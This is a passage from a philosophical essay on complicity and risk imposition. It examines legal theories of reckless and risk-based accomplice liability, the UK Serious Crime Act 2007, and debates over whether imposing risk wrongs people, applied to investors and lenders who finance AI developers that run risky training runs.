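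Kadish accepts the first reason for only some crimes. The employee is not a burglar, because he lacked the intent to steal that burglary requires. But if the principal's crime is itself one of recklessness, a reckless accomplice has the mental state it requires. The father who lends his car to a wild and inept son disregards a serious risk to other people by giving him the keys, just as the son disregards it by driving as he does.

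The English criminal lawyer Glanville Williams disagreed. He said the father's fault was "recklessness in the keeping of keys", whereas the charge was about reckless driving. Kadish replies that complicity always works this way. Someone who passes a weapon to an attacker does not strike the blow either, and the law requires only that his fault be equivalent. The reply seems right, and it makes endangerment a better charge than most for a critic of AI finance. The critic need not claim that investors share an intent to kill, because the developer is not assumed to have one.

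A further difficulty is that each additional person in the chain lowers the odds of harm. Suppose there is a one in two chance that Ben will drive if Ana lends him the car, and a one in fifty chance that he will hit somebody if he does. Her loan then carries a one in a hundred chance of injury, half the risk that Ben takes when he sets off. Kadish concedes that with enough people in the chain the risk may become too small to count as reckless, though he thinks one intervening person need not make it that small.

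The difficulty is smaller if the wrong is endangerment. Ana must then consider the one-in-two chance that Ben will endanger people, not the chance that he will injure them. Likewise, a financier may be almost certain that a developer will train its next model and still think a catastrophe unlikely. If training the model is wrongful endangerment, the near-certainty that it will happen is what counts in judging the financier's complicity. The small chance of catastrophe still matters because it bears on whether the developer is doing wrong.

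### Ordinary business and other people's choices

Williams thought that a general rule of reckless complicity would be absurd, because it would make criminals of the taxi driver who suspects that his passenger is up to no good and the barman who realises that a customer may drive home drunk. Kadish agrees that mere suspicion should not be enough, but recklessness as the *Model Penal Code* defines it requires much more. He remarks, "People aren't all that unpredictable," and does not see why ordinary life would be less secure than it already is under laws against recklessly causing harm, if a jury could find such recklessness beyond reasonable doubt.

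He would add safeguards. A person who shows an arsonist how to fasten his seat belt has helped him, and so has someone who rinses a drunken guest's glass, but neither should be liable. A law on reckless complicity could therefore cover only help that substantially facilitates the crime, and perhaps only serious crimes. The first limit would protect the saver with a pension fund, but it might not protect a company that supplies a developer with most of its computing power.

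Kadish concludes that the chief obstacle is individualism. To show how strongly it influences us, he describes a driver who takes a car with bald tyres and bad brakes over a mountain road in winter, skids and kills a hitchhiker. We do not think the driver less culpable because the accident also needed a sudden rainstorm, a drop in temperature and a hitchhiker in the wrong place, but we would if it had needed another person's reckless choice instead. Kadish suspects that this difference comes from a deep-seated belief that human actions are causes and not effects, which he does not find convincing on reflection. Gardner's account of accomplices shows that one can share more of that belief than Kadish does without giving up the second view.

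Kadish is reluctant to extend the criminal law in practice because he believes that the United States already overuses it and often uses it badly. He would prefer narrow statutes for the clearest cases, such as leaving a child with someone known to be violent. English law has since become stricter about intention. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *R v Jogee* that an accessory must intentionally assist or encourage the crime and know its essential features.

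One compromise would be to make an exception for enabling, which means giving someone the means or opportunity to do wrong. People can easily enable a crime without wanting it, but it is hard to encourage one by accident. Kadish gives the example of a police officer who leaves his gun unattended in a playground. The officer is surely to blame if someone picks it up and uses it. Capital and computing power are also means, so the exception would cover many financiers but not those who merely praise a developer or advise others to invest in it.

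Legal rules do not fix the limits of moral complicity. Mellema, in *Legal versus Moral Complicity*, argues that the moral notion "casts a wider net" than the legal one, except for strict consequentialists, so people who narrowly avoid legal complicity may still be morally complicit. Kadish's reasons for restraint also support this distinction, because they concern the state's power to punish, and a critic who asks a bank not to renew a developer's credit is not asking the state to punish anyone.

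## The view that risky assistance is wrong whatever the assisted party does

On the first two views, what Ana is responsible for depends on what Ben does after she gives him the keys. If he walks home, there is no drunken drive for her to be complicit in. On the third view, she does wrong when she hands him the keys, whatever he does afterward.

On this view, whether Ana's loan to Ben is wrong depends on what he was likely to do, given what she knew, and not on what he did. The loan is risky because he is drunk and means to drive, and it would be harmless if he only wanted to fetch his coat from the back seat.

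### Judging the helper by her own act

Suppose Ana parks on a steep street above a school without setting the handbrake, and the car stays where it is all afternoon. Most people would say she shouldn't have left it like that, whether or not it rolled. Now suppose she creates the same chance of injury through what Ben, who is drunk, might do. It is hard to see why that chance should count against her when it depends on gravity but not when it depends on a drunk man. Ferzan argues along these lines in *Conspiracy, Complicity, and the Scope of Contemplated Crime*. She thinks that when people decide what they may do, they have to allow for other people's choices just as they do for other events.

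Ben is an adult and is certainly responsible for his own driving, but his responsibility doesn't remove hers or make him any less likely to drive.

A lender may wire money to a developer in March and have nothing further to do with the project, while the developer makes its decisions in September. If morality is supposed to guide action, as Lepora and Goodin hold, we have to judge what the lender does in March. The English lawyer Richard Buxton made much the same point about criminal helpers in 1969. He thought that they commit the act the law is meant to forbid when they give the help, and that it takes "great artificiality of reasoning" to tie their guilt to what the perpetrator does next.

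### Yeager, Kaiserman and Ferzan

Yeager (1996), in *Helping, Doing, and the Grammar of Complicity*, takes up Buxton's suggestion and argues that complicity is fundamentally a "risk-based" wrong. He points out that the law accepts very weak causal links between help and crime. Someone who lends an attacker a smock, to keep the victim's blood off his suit, counts as having made a difference to the attack. Someone who opens a door for a burglar may count even if the burglar climbs in through the window. Yeager thinks that "cause" has lost its ordinary meaning in such cases, and that lawyers stretch it because they assume that a helper must have some connection with the crime. He would look instead at the helper's connection with the criminal. In his view, she deserves punishment for taking an excessive risk by joining herself to someone else's criminal purpose, whether or not her help was any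 use.

Yeager also denies that helping someone commit a crime is a way of attempting it. A person who asks a friend to try to score a basket against Michael Jordan has not tried to score against Jordan. Helping is a different kind of act, and he wants the law to name it separately, with terms such as facilitating or counselling.

Yeager's proposal covers only helpers whose attitude is "more antisocial than that of indifference". That may not include Ana, who just wants Ben to get home, or an investor who would be delighted if the risk turned out to be zero. The proposal also depends on the claim that criminals do better in company than alone, which Yeager admits nobody has properly tested.

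Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, would abolish accomplice liability because it convicts people of crimes they did not commit. American courts have treated someone who held a thief's baby while he robbed a till as guilty of theft, and someone who brought a bootlegger his lunch as guilty of making bootleg liquor. But accomplice liability can also be too lenient. Suppose one man hands another a gun that he knows is loaded, but swears that it holds blanks. The second man fires it at someone to frighten her and kills her. He did not mean to hurt her, so he is not a murderer, and the liar cannot be an accomplice to a murder that nobody committed. Courts can sometimes avoid this result by treating the second man as the liar's tool, but Kaiserman doubts that this always works.

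In place of accomplice liability he proposes new crimes of contributing to the causing of a harm, with longer sentences for larger contributions. He measures the size of a contribution like this:

contribution of one event = (probability of the harm given that event) ÷ (the sum of these probabilities for all the events that jointly caused the harm)

Suppose a death had three joint causes: the killer's determination, the gun a dealer sold him and a tip about where the victim was hiding. Guns are common and the victim was hard to find, so the probability of the death was 0.3 given the determination, 0.3 given the gun and 0.9 given the tip. These probabilities add up to 1.5, so the dealer's contribution is 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 20 per cent, and the informant's is 0.9 ÷ 1.5, or 60 per cent.

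The formula applies only if somebody has died. If the buyer loses the gun on the way home, or changes his mind and turns himself in, Kaiserman holds that the dealer has only tried to help. He objects that accounts like Yeager's give no way to distinguish this dealer from one whose gun killed someone. He thinks that as long as the law distinguishes killing from trying to kill, it should also distinguish helping from trying to help.

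Ferzan's theoretical work, partly with Larry Alexander, goes furthest. She would replace complicity and conspiracy with "a blanket recklessness offense", covering anyone who recklessly increases the risk of another person's wrongdoing, and she would punish the increased risk whether or not the other person went on to offend. She illustrates the fault with a California case, *People v. Zielesch*. Zielesch bailed a methamphetamine user out of jail and armed him, on the understanding that he would kill the lover of Zielesch's estranged wife. The man took methamphetamine and, before getting near his target, shot and killed a police officer who had stopped his car. The court held Zielesch guilty of the officer's murder because of the plot against the lover. Ferzan argues that, regardless of the plot, Zielesch was reckless about death when he gave a gun to a violent and unstable addict, and that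 he would have been just as reckless if no officer had stopped the car.

She does not recommend enacting the offence now, because it would give police, prosecutors and juries too much discretion over which risks are "substantial" and "unjustifiable". As an interim reform, she would keep accomplice liability and extend it to cover knowing as well as intentional help.

The three proposals give different answers when no harm results. Ferzan's blanket offence would cover Ana as long as the risk was serious enough and she was aware of it. Yeager's would cover her only if her attitude was bad enough. Kaiserman's new crimes would not cover her, even if Ben had driven home drunk and just missed Carla, because each of them requires a harm. Kaiserman allows that the state may be justified in punishing risky conduct such as drunk driving in its own right, so he could accept a separate offence of lending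 a car to a drunk. But he supports the third view only in part, because he agrees that helpers should answer for what they themselves have done but describes what they have done in terms of harm.

### Laws that don't wait for the principal

Part 2 of the United Kingdom's *Serious Crime Act 2007*, in force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since October 2008, creates three offences of this kind. Each requires an act "capable of encouraging or assisting" an offence, but they differ in the state of mind they require.

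| Section | State of mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **44** | The helper intends to encourage or assist the offence. It is not enough that this was a foreseeable result of the act. | Ana gives Ben the keys so that he can drive home, knowing that he is drunk. |
| **45** | The helper believes that someone will commit the offence and that the act will encourage or assist it. | Ana doesn't mind how Ben gets home, but she is sure he will drive. |
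| **46** | The helper believes that someone will commit at least one of several offences, without knowing which, and that the act will encourage or assist at least one of them. | Someone lends a van, believing that the borrower will commit either robbery or arson. |

Section 49 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007* makes a person liable for assisting an offence "whether or not" anyone commits it. According to the Act's explanatory notes, which are the source of the van example, the help need not have the effect the helper expected. The maximum penalty is generally the same as for the assisted offence.

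Belief is a demanding test. If Ana thinks there is a one in three chance that Ben will drive, she doesn't believe that he will, so section 45 does not apply to her, although Ferzan's blanket offence might. But it is enough to believe that someone will commit the offence if certain conditions are met, so a lender who is sure that a borrower will break the law if a competitor gets ahead already has the necessary belief. Sections 45 and 46 do not make it an offence to help someone in the belief that he will go on to help a third person commit a crime.

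Section 50 gives the accused a defence if he proves that his act was reasonable in the circumstances as he knew them, or as he reasonably believed them to be. Courts consider the seriousness of the anticipated offence, the purpose for which the accused claims to have acted and any authority he claims to have had. All of this concerns the helper's own position when he gave the help. Financing an AI developer would fall under the Act only if the developer planned to commit an offence, but a moral critic would ask a financier much the same questions that courts consider under section 50.

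The American *Model Penal Code* has a similar effect, but it classifies the help as an attempt. Under section 5.01(3), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, a person whose conduct is "designed to aid another to commit a crime" is guilty of attempting that crime even if the other person neither commits nor attempts it, provided that her conduct would have made her an accomplice if he had committed it. New Jersey's statute, reproduced on the website LegalFix, uses almost exactly the same wording. Yeager objects to this classification with his basketball example, since Ana has not attempted to drive drunk. The British offences avoid the problem because they make the help itself the crime.

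In 2013 the House of Commons Justice Committee's *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007* called the provisions on encouraging or assisting crime "tortuous", echoing a Court of Appeal judgment from the same year. The committee accepted that such offences are bound to be complicated, because a court has to consider both the helper's state of mind and what the helper thought about the principal's. But it found that Parliament had made matters worse by creating three offences when the Law Commission, the official law reform body, had recommended two. According to the Law Gazette, the report found the sections difficult for lawyers, "let alone for defendants, jurors and lay-people". The difficulty mattered in practice because prosecutors had used the offences in a substantial number of cases after the riots of 2011. The committee asked for the provisions to be reassessed in 2016 and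 said that the government should consider revising or replacing Part 2 if the courts could not settle what it meant. The three sections were still in force in July 2026.

The committee complained about the drafting but did not dispute that a helper can be guilty when the principal does nothing. Still, if lawyers struggle to say what a helper must believe about another person's state of mind, a critic should be careful about claiming to know what an investor believed about a developer's.

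### When the help is wasted or the principal stops

In case 1, Ben leaves Ana's keys on the table and drives off in his own car. In case 2, he takes her keys, gets behind the wheel and then walks home. On the first two views, Ana is complicit in neither case, at least if complicity requires both that the help works and that the wrong happens. The accounts on which she is complicit depend on what her help might have done, which is the third view's test. On the third view, Ana did the same wrong both times. Section 45 would apply to her in both cases if she was sure that Ben would drive her car. Under the Code, she could be an accomplice to Ben's drive in case 1, because attempting to aid counts as complicity, and guilty of an attempt under section 5.01(3) in case 2.

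A financial version of case 2, with invented figures, shows what the view implies. In March a lender agrees to provide two billion dollars for a training run. The lender has read the developer's risk assessment, which estimates a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if the run goes ahead. We assume that nothing about the project justifies a risk of that size. The lender thinks the run has an 80 per cent chance of happening with the loan and a 20 per cent chance without it. The developer buys the machines with the money. In September, a week before the run is due to start, its directors reread the assessment and cancel the run.

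As of March, the loan raised the probability of a catastrophe by (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.001, or six in ten thousand. If the catastrophe would have killed everyone alive, that is an expected loss of 4.8 million lives. The developer never ran the dangerous system, so there was no endangerment for the lender to be complicit in. On the third view, the lender still did wrong and can take no credit for the cancellation. The lender's position would be the same if the directors had cancelled because of a power shortage, although we would think less of the directors.

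The lender's best defence is that it expected the developer to stop. If the developer had a record of cancelling risky projects, or if the loan agreement made the run conditional on outside testing, 80 per cent was too high and the loan may have been acceptable. But this defence works only if the lender had those reasons in March. If it never asked how the developer made such decisions, it can't cite what happened in September as proof that the loan was safe.

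It is less clear whom the lender wronged. The developer exposed nobody to the system, so the lender only created a chance that the developer would create a chance of catastrophe. Anyone who thinks pure risks wrong nobody will say the same of a risk of a risk. They could still call the lender reckless, but they would be criticising how it made its decision, and no particular person would have a complaint against it.

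### Is the wrong still shared?

George Fletcher, a criminal law theorist whom Yeager quotes, would reject the third view outright. "There is no social wrong in acting to aid the crime of another," he writes, unless the aid furthers the crime or strengthens the criminal's resolve. Contributing is part of being an accessory. Even someone who finds this too strong may feel that the third view leaves something out. When Ben drives past Carla in Ana's car, Ana has a connection with that drive, and with Carla, that she would not have if he had walked home. We miss this difference if we consider only the risk she took in handing over the keys.

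The third view can accept that they are different. Ana can do one wrong by handing over the keys and become complicit in another when Ben drives. English law allows for both, since the 2007 Act left accomplice liability in place. The worry that something has been left out is more damaging to Yeager, who would replace accomplice liability with a risk-based wrong, than to someone who would only add one. Fletcher's objection doesn't apply to Kaiserman's new crimes, because they require an actual contribution to a harm.

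A charge that stands on its own also has the advantage of accuracy. Kaiserman cites a survey in England in which nearly 80 per cent of people thought murder charges inappropriate for those who help or encourage others to kill. A financier might likewise accept that it lent recklessly but deny, with some justification, that it built anything. Such a charge also works when the helper knows more than the principal. An investor with stakes in several AI developers might learn from one developer's confidential tests that a training method is dangerous, then fund a second developer that reasonably believes the method is safe. The second developer may not be reckless at all, so there may be no culpable endangerment for the investor to share in, even though the investor has behaved worse than most accomplices.

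### Suppliers of dangerous trades

Ferzan raises the other main objection against her own blanket offence. If raising the risk of someone else's wrongdoing is enough for guilt, shopkeepers are guilty when they sell condoms they suspect a prostitute will use, champagne bound for a high school graduation party, or a knife that is later used in a stabbing. The objection is more serious for the third view than for the second, because under the second a supplier is guilty only if the customer goes on to do wrong, and the third drops that condition.

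The risk must also be unjustified given what the supplier knows, and a shop that sells a thousand kitchen knives to people who want to cook has little reason to expect a stabbing. Suppliers can also defend a risk by pointing to the good the trade does, as section 50's reasonableness test allows. Most lenders to airlines and chemical plants would pass this test. A lender who knows that a particular plant has switched off its alarms probably would not, and it seems right to blame that lender before any explosion.

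Ferzan's interim reform would protect merchants more directly by exempting those who sell "readily available lawful goods and services at market price", unless they intend the crime. A courier company that knowingly carries illegal shipments of medicine from Canada would be exempt. In AI, the exemption would plausibly cover a cloud company that rents out standard machines at list price, and perhaps someone who buys a few shares on a stock exchange. It would be much harder to apply to a lender that negotiates a multibillion-dollar loan for a single data centre.

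But the exemption is too generous as a moral test. Kaiserman describes a gun dealer who sells a gun to a customer she knows wants to kill a particular man, though she does not want the man to die. If guns are lawful and easy to buy, and she charges the usual price, Ferzan's exemption covers her. She has still done something terrible, even though it may be sensible to stop prosecutors from second-guessing every sale.

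### Withdrawal

If the wrong is complete when Ana hands over the keys, it may seem too late for her to undo it. Part 2 of the British Act comes close to this position because it contains no defence of withdrawal. Ana could run after Ben, take back the keys and still be guilty.

The *Model Penal Code* is more lenient towards attempts, but it sets strict conditions. Under section 5.01(4), a person has a defence if he abandons his effort or prevents the crime, in circumstances that show "a complete and voluntary renunciation of his criminal purpose". The renunciation is not voluntary if he gives up because new circumstances have made detection more likely or the crime harder. It is not complete if he is only waiting for a better moment or has moved on to a similar target. The wording covers would-be perpetrators and does not mention helpers charged under section 5.01(3). One person's renunciation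 also does not protect an accomplice who did not join in it, so Ben may have a defence when he decides against driving, but his decision does not give Ana one.

These conditions are easy to apply to finance. An investor who sells because new regulation threatens profits does not renounce voluntarily. If she moves the money to a rival developer with the same plans, or intends to buy back in next year, her renunciation is not complete.

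Whether she can still reduce the risk is morally more urgent, and her motives matter less to that question. A lender that cancels a loan only because it fears lawsuits deserves little praise, but the cancellation protects people just as well as a principled one would. Even if an investor sells her shares to someone else for the best of reasons, the developer still has the money she put in, just as Ben still has the keys if Ana sells the car to a friend. She would do more good by refusing to release money that the developer has not yet drawn, enforcing safety conditions in the contract, voting against the dangerous project or warning a regulator. She has more reason than a bystander to do these things because she helped create the danger.

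Sometimes leaving would make things worse, for example if a less careful lender would take over. Staying can then be better, provided the lender uses its position to influence the developer. A lender that has never asked the developer to change anything can hardly claim to be staying for the sake of its influence.

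## Does imposing a risk wrong people who are never harmed?

The sceptic's argument depends on the premise that exposing people to a risk does not wrong them unless harm follows. A critic can deny this by claiming either that a risk is itself a harm to whoever bears it, or that people sometimes wrong others without harming them.

Smith's example of Russian roulette on a sleeper helps distinguish the two claims. Suppose Max puts one round into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at Ella while she sleeps, and pulls the trigger for fun. The hammer falls on an empty chamber. Smith is surely right that Max acted wrongly, but it is much less clear that he harmed Ella, since her health, plans and peace of mind are just what they would have been if he had not done it.

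Someone can be complicit in a wrong that harms no one. Suppose a caretaker lends a stranger the key to a flat while the owner is abroad, and the stranger naps on the sofa for an hour and leaves everything as he found it. The owner has lost nothing, but the stranger had no right to be there, and the caretaker helped him. Likewise, if a friend lent Max the revolver knowing what he meant to do with it, the friend is complicit if Max did wrong, even if Ella is no worse off.

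Whether risks are harms still matters for other purposes. As Rowe points out, many people think that a wrongdoer owes compensation only to those he has harmed, so treating risks as harms would mean that many more people are owed compensation. Also, on some moral theories, an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Anyone who accepts such a theory and denies that risks are harms will struggle to explain what was bad about Max's game.

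### Is a risk itself a harm?

The main defenders of the claim that imposing a risk is itself a harm start from Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to a person's legitimate interests. They then have to identify an interest that a risk sets back even if the feared outcome never happens.

In *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), Claire Finkelstein proposes that people have an interest in avoiding unwanted risks. Other things being equal, people would rather not face a chance of harm, and she thinks thwarting this preference makes them worse off. On her view, Max lowers Ella's welfare by giving her a one in six chance of death, even though she never knows about the risk. If the gun had fired, he would have done her a further, much greater harm.

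Treating risk as a harm in itself creates a problem of double counting. If a broken leg and the risk of one are separate harms, someone who breaks a leg after being at risk seems worse off than someone with an identical break and no earlier risk. The risk of that risk would count too, and so on without end. Placani (2017) answers in *When the Risk of Harm Harms* that the final harm absorbs the risks that led to it, much as a plant includes the seed it grew from, so the risk counts separately only if the harm never occurs.

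The legal philosopher John Oberdiek appeals to autonomy instead. Following Joseph Raz, he holds that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of acceptable options. Someone who lays a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even from a person who never goes that way. Oberdiek says the same of a bullet that passes just beside a man's head. One step to the left would have killed him, so for a moment he was less free to move safely. The man may never notice, but Oberdiek thinks the loss affects his "normative life" even if it leaves his body and experience untouched.

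It is hard to say which option Ella lost, since she was asleep and was not about to choose anything. Placani gives the example of a gunman who fires at someone in a coma. The shot plainly matters morally, but it does not reduce the person's options at all. According to a critical review of Oberdiek in the online law journal Jotwell (2013), risks "limit" options only in a metaphorical sense. That seems right for Max's revolver, at least. A real trap would have caught Ella if she had stepped on it, but an empty chamber would not have stopped her from doing anything. Even where a risk does remove an option, the loss seems too minor to explain what is wrong, since a woman who survived an attempted murder would not complain mainly that it had restricted her movements.

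Placani thinks the intended victim would complain that somebody had tried to kill her. On Placani's account, targeting a person for harm denies her equal moral standing. That sets back her interest in dignity even if she never finds out, so the act both wrongs and harms her. But Placani defends this conclusion only for people who raise the chance of harm in order to cause it, without the victim's consent. She sets aside a man who puts obstacles on a drag-racing course to make the race more exciting and who would be devastated if anyone got hurt. Max doesn't intend harm either if he wants only the thrill. Nor does Ben, who is just trying to get home, or an AI developer that hopes its system will be safe. Placani allows that reckless risks can damage dignity too, but she does not work out which ones do.

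In *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003), Stephen Perry denies that any of this amounts to harm. He distinguishes core interests, such as life and health, from interests that derive from them. Ella has an interest in Max not firing at her only because she has an interest in not being shot. Max set back only the derived interest, and Perry counts only setbacks to core interests as harms. Placani replies that Perry assumes that risks don't set back core interests, although he lists dignity among them. She is right about that, but on her view Max harms Ella just by failing to respect her, so saying that he harmed her adds very little to saying that he wronged her.

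Rowe argues that a risk cannot interfere with anyone's interests, however we understand risk. If the risk is only a matter of what Max believes or has evidence for, it exists in his mind and does nothing to Ella. If it is a real chance in the world, we should be able to say when it harms her. Rowe imagines a lottery machine holding twenty balls, wired to a gun that will fire at an unsuspecting man if ball 13 comes out. Before anyone switches the machine on, there is no risk, and once a ball has come out, the risk is over. Any harm from the risk itself must therefore happen while the balls are tumbling. Suppose a perfect predictor knows then that ball 13 will not come out, and tells someone whose job is to protect the man's interests. She would not pay anything to remove the risk, although she would have a reason to pay if the risk were itself a harm.

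Finkelstein could say that real guardians have no perfect predictor, and that they would pay. Rowe answers that their ignorance is then what makes the risk matter, so the risk again depends on somebody's state of mind. This looks like a serious problem for both Finkelstein and Oberdiek. Against Placani, Rowe argues that Max would insult Ella just as much if the round were a blank that he believed to be live. The insult comes from his act and doesn't depend on any real chance of killing her. Rowe adds that Max's act is less wrong than it would be if risks were harms.

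In *Risk, Death and Harm* (2003), the legal scholar Matthew Adler criticises regulators for relying on risk in the frequentist sense, which measures it by how often harm occurs among people in similar circumstances. He argues that imposing such a risk should not be a tort or a crime, at least if torts and crimes require harm, as he thinks they may. Endangerment laws like New York's would then need a basis other than harm. A critic of AI finance is in the same position and would do better not to rely on the claim that imposing a risk is itself a harm.

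### Rights against risk

Perhaps Ella had a right that Max not do this to her. Judith Jarvis Thomson discusses the case in *Rights, Restitution, and Risk* (1986). She says that if there was no bullet under the firing pin, the player does not harm the victim, so harm cannot explain how he infringed her rights. Ella would need a separate right against the risk. Such a right is plausible when the chance is one in six, but almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Thomson considers restricting the right to high risks, which leaves open how high a risk must be to count.

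Heidi Hurd, another legal philosopher, thinks it is circular to call risking a wrong in itself. She argues that people risk committing a wrong, so the risking cannot itself be that wrong. Placani replies that two different wrongs are involved. She imagines a daughter who takes aim at her mother from a distance, meaning to kill her, until a car gets in the way. Killing her mother would have been one wrong, and taking aim was another, which the car did not undo. The reply seems correct, since a rule can forbid firing revolvers at sleeping people, or leaving a toddler beside a swimming pool, without being circular.

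Robert Nozick saw that risk creates a special difficulty for theories of rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he treats rights as boundaries around each person. Others may not cross them without consent, though he sometimes allows people to cross and pay compensation. With a risky act, nobody knows in advance whose boundary it will cross, or whether it will cross any. Nozick considers three policies:

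- Forbid the act.
- Allow it if the person who does it compensates anyone whose boundary is in fact crossed.
- Allow it if that person compensates everyone exposed to the risk, whether or not their boundaries are crossed.

The first policy would forbid most of ordinary life if it applied to every risk. The second would let Max play without paying anything as long as he was lucky, and it offers little to a victim who is dead. The third would require a motorist to find and pay every pedestrian she passed. Nozick could not see how a theory of natural rights could set a principled threshold at which the probability of harm makes a risk unacceptable. Rowe notes that David McCarthy has since defended compensation for risks that harm nobody. If McCarthy is right, even a claim to compensation does not depend on treating risks as harms.

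### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualism, whose best-known version is T. M. Scanlon's, requires us to treat people according to principles that they could not reasonably reject, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. We compare what each person could say against a principle with what others could say for it. Ella could object that a principle allowing roulette on sleepers gives her a one in six chance of dying. Max could say only that he enjoys the game. She can reasonably reject the principle, so he wrongs her by acting on it. The empty chamber makes no difference, because the principle was just as hard to justify before he pulled the trigger.

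Contractualism gets harder to apply when a risk is small and the activity is useful. Suppose a delivery network gives each of a million people a one in a million chance of being killed in a year. On average, one of them will die that year. Contractualists disagree about whose objection to consider.

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends the ex ante view, on which the strength of a person's claim depends on her prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. Each of the million can object only to a tiny chance of death, and the deliveries may benefit each of them enough to outweigh that risk. So the network is probably permissible. On the ex post view, we consider the objection of whoever dies. That objection is far stronger than anyone's objection to slower deliveries, so the network looks impermissible, as does nearly everything else a large society does.

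Frick's view thus handles ordinary life well, but Korbinian Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that it has implications contractualists would find very hard to accept, and he recommends the ex post approach instead. One such implication might concern a state that picks one citizen by lot each year for a lethal medical experiment that saves thousands. The policy would improve everyone's prospects, but most people would still think the experiment monstrous. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view also cannot explain why the victims of a permissible risky practice should receive compensation. If the delivery network was justifiable to everyone beforehand, the family of the person it kills seems to have no complaint.

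A third version, which Bastian Steuwer defends in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, discounts people's complaints only when the risk is objective, meaning a real chance in the world, and not when it merely reflects ignorance about who will suffer. This would help with some lotteries, but much then depends on whether a risk is objective, which may be hard to tell with a new technology.

All three versions can imply that Max acted wrongly. Even the ex post view can, because it requires us to assess a principle for everyone who might live under it, and about one sleeper in six would die under a principle that allowed roulette.

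### Deriving the wrong from the harm at stake

The natural explanation of why Max acted wrongly is that he could have killed the woman he put at risk. This explanation appeals to a death that didn't occur, whereas Finkelstein, Oberdiek and Placani all look for something that the risk did to the victim.

Parr and Slavny (2019), in *What's Wrong with Risk?*, build a theory on that answer. They observe that if it is wrong to do something, it is sometimes wrong to risk doing it, and that this seems true whatever makes the act wrong. Suppose a man who has promised to witness his sister's wedding risks sleeping through it by staying out drinking until dawn. The wrongness of taking this risk is surely connected to the wrongness of breaking promises. Parr and Slavny's Separation Objection is that accounts explaining all wrongful risks by their effect on safety or autonomy miss this connection. Their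 Determinism Objection is that neither harm nor lost autonomy can explain why pure risks are wrong in a deterministic world, where Ella was certain to live once the cylinder had been spun.

They propose the Buck-Passing Account, which holds that when it is wrong to risk an act, it is wrong because the agent raises the probability of the facts that would make the act itself wrong. Killing Ella would be wrong because it would end her life, deprive her of her future and violate her rights, and Max made all of that more likely. The account also explains why risking her death is worse than risking a bruise, since the facts he makes more likely are much worse.

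On this account, risking someone's death is wrong because it raises the probability of the facts that make killing wrong. The account works less well when some of those facts are already present. Suppose Max plays Russian roulette on Ella because he hates her and hopes to kill her, and suppose that killing is wrong partly because of the killer's intention. Max already has that intention when he pulls the trigger, so it counts against him directly, and his act does not make it more probable. The account may also merely redescribe the problem, since raising the probability of the facts that make killing wrong is pretty much the same thing as risking killing, and the account was meant to explain why that is wrong.

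A simpler version avoids both difficulties by saying that risking a killing is wrong because killing is wrong. Thomson's observation that nobody got hurt does not rule this out, because killing is wrong whether or not Max killed anyone. That general truth explains why he should not have played, since playing might well have killed someone.

This seems the best explanation of what Max did wrong, and it fits the AI case easily. If causing a catastrophe would be wrong, that is already a reason not to do something that might cause one. But this reason alone doesn't determine when a risk is acceptable. It is right to give a starving stranger a meal despite a small chance of food poisoning, though it would be wrong if the food were certain to make him ill. The reason must therefore get stronger as harm becomes more likely, and other considerations can outweigh it.

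### The paralysis objection

If every imposed risk wrongs someone, the cook in Smith's example wrongs her neighbour by making toast, and a careful driver wrongs everyone she passes. Since nobody can live without imposing risks, nobody could avoid doing wrong. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Shelly Kagan presses a version of it in *The Limits of Morality* (1991) against those who believe in a strict prohibition on harming. If the prohibition covers only acts that in fact cause harm, it leaves out Russian roulette when the gun doesn't fire, and if it covers risks too, it seems to forbid almost everything.

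A probability threshold, such as Thomson's restriction to high risks, would separate roulette at one in six from driving to work, but probability alone does not seem to explain the difference. It would still be wrong for Max to fire the revolver at Ella for fun if it had a thousand chambers, or ten thousand. Yet a surgeon may impose a far greater risk on an unconscious patient to save her life. A low threshold would forbid too much, and a high one would permit Max's game if the revolver had enough chambers.

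Another reply appeals to a fair exchange of risks. Most of us drive, or depend on people who do, so each of us imposes a small risk on others, accepts a similar one from them and gains from the arrangement. George Fletcher made reciprocity central to liability for accidents, in a theory of tort law that Hurd (2003) examines in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, adds that the arrangement must be equitable and benefit the person exposed. These conditions are needed because reciprocal risks can still be unacceptable, as they would be if Ella and Max took turns creeping into each other's rooms at night and playing roulette on each other.

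The third reply is that imposing a risk requires a reasonable justification, and that driving usually has one. Hansson holds that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, which good enough reasons can override. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, accepts much of this without relying on the language of rights. He holds that someone who imposes a risk has to justify it to each person exposed, and that larger benefits to other people are not enough by themselves to justify exposing someone to a risk of extreme suffering without their consent. The kind of benefit also matters. He imagines driving a badly injured person to hospital a little less carefully than usual, to save her from chronic pain. This seems right even though it slightly increases the danger to pedestrians. Driving the same way just to make somebody's pleasure more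 intense would be much harder to defend.

Of the three replies, justification best explains our judgements. It accounts for the cases of the driver, the surgeon and the thousand-chamber gun. It can also include what is right in the other two replies, since the size of a risk and the fairness of its distribution both affect whether it is justified. And it answers the sceptic without implying that every motorist does wrong. Max and the driver both give someone a reason to object, but Max does wrong because, unlike the driver, Max has no adequate answer.

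### A small chance of killing everyone

These replies were designed mainly for risks such as driving, where many people each face a small and largely independent chance of harm, but an AI catastrophe might kill everyone at once. The table compares two hypothetical activities, both of which give each of eight billion people a one in a million chance of death.

| | Separate risks | One shared risk |
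|---|---|---|
| **Each person's chance of death** | One in a million | One in a million |
| **Expected number of deaths** | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| **Chance that nobody dies** | Practically zero | 999,999 in a million |
| **What happens if things go badly** | Thousands of people die and the rest carry on. | Everyone dies. |

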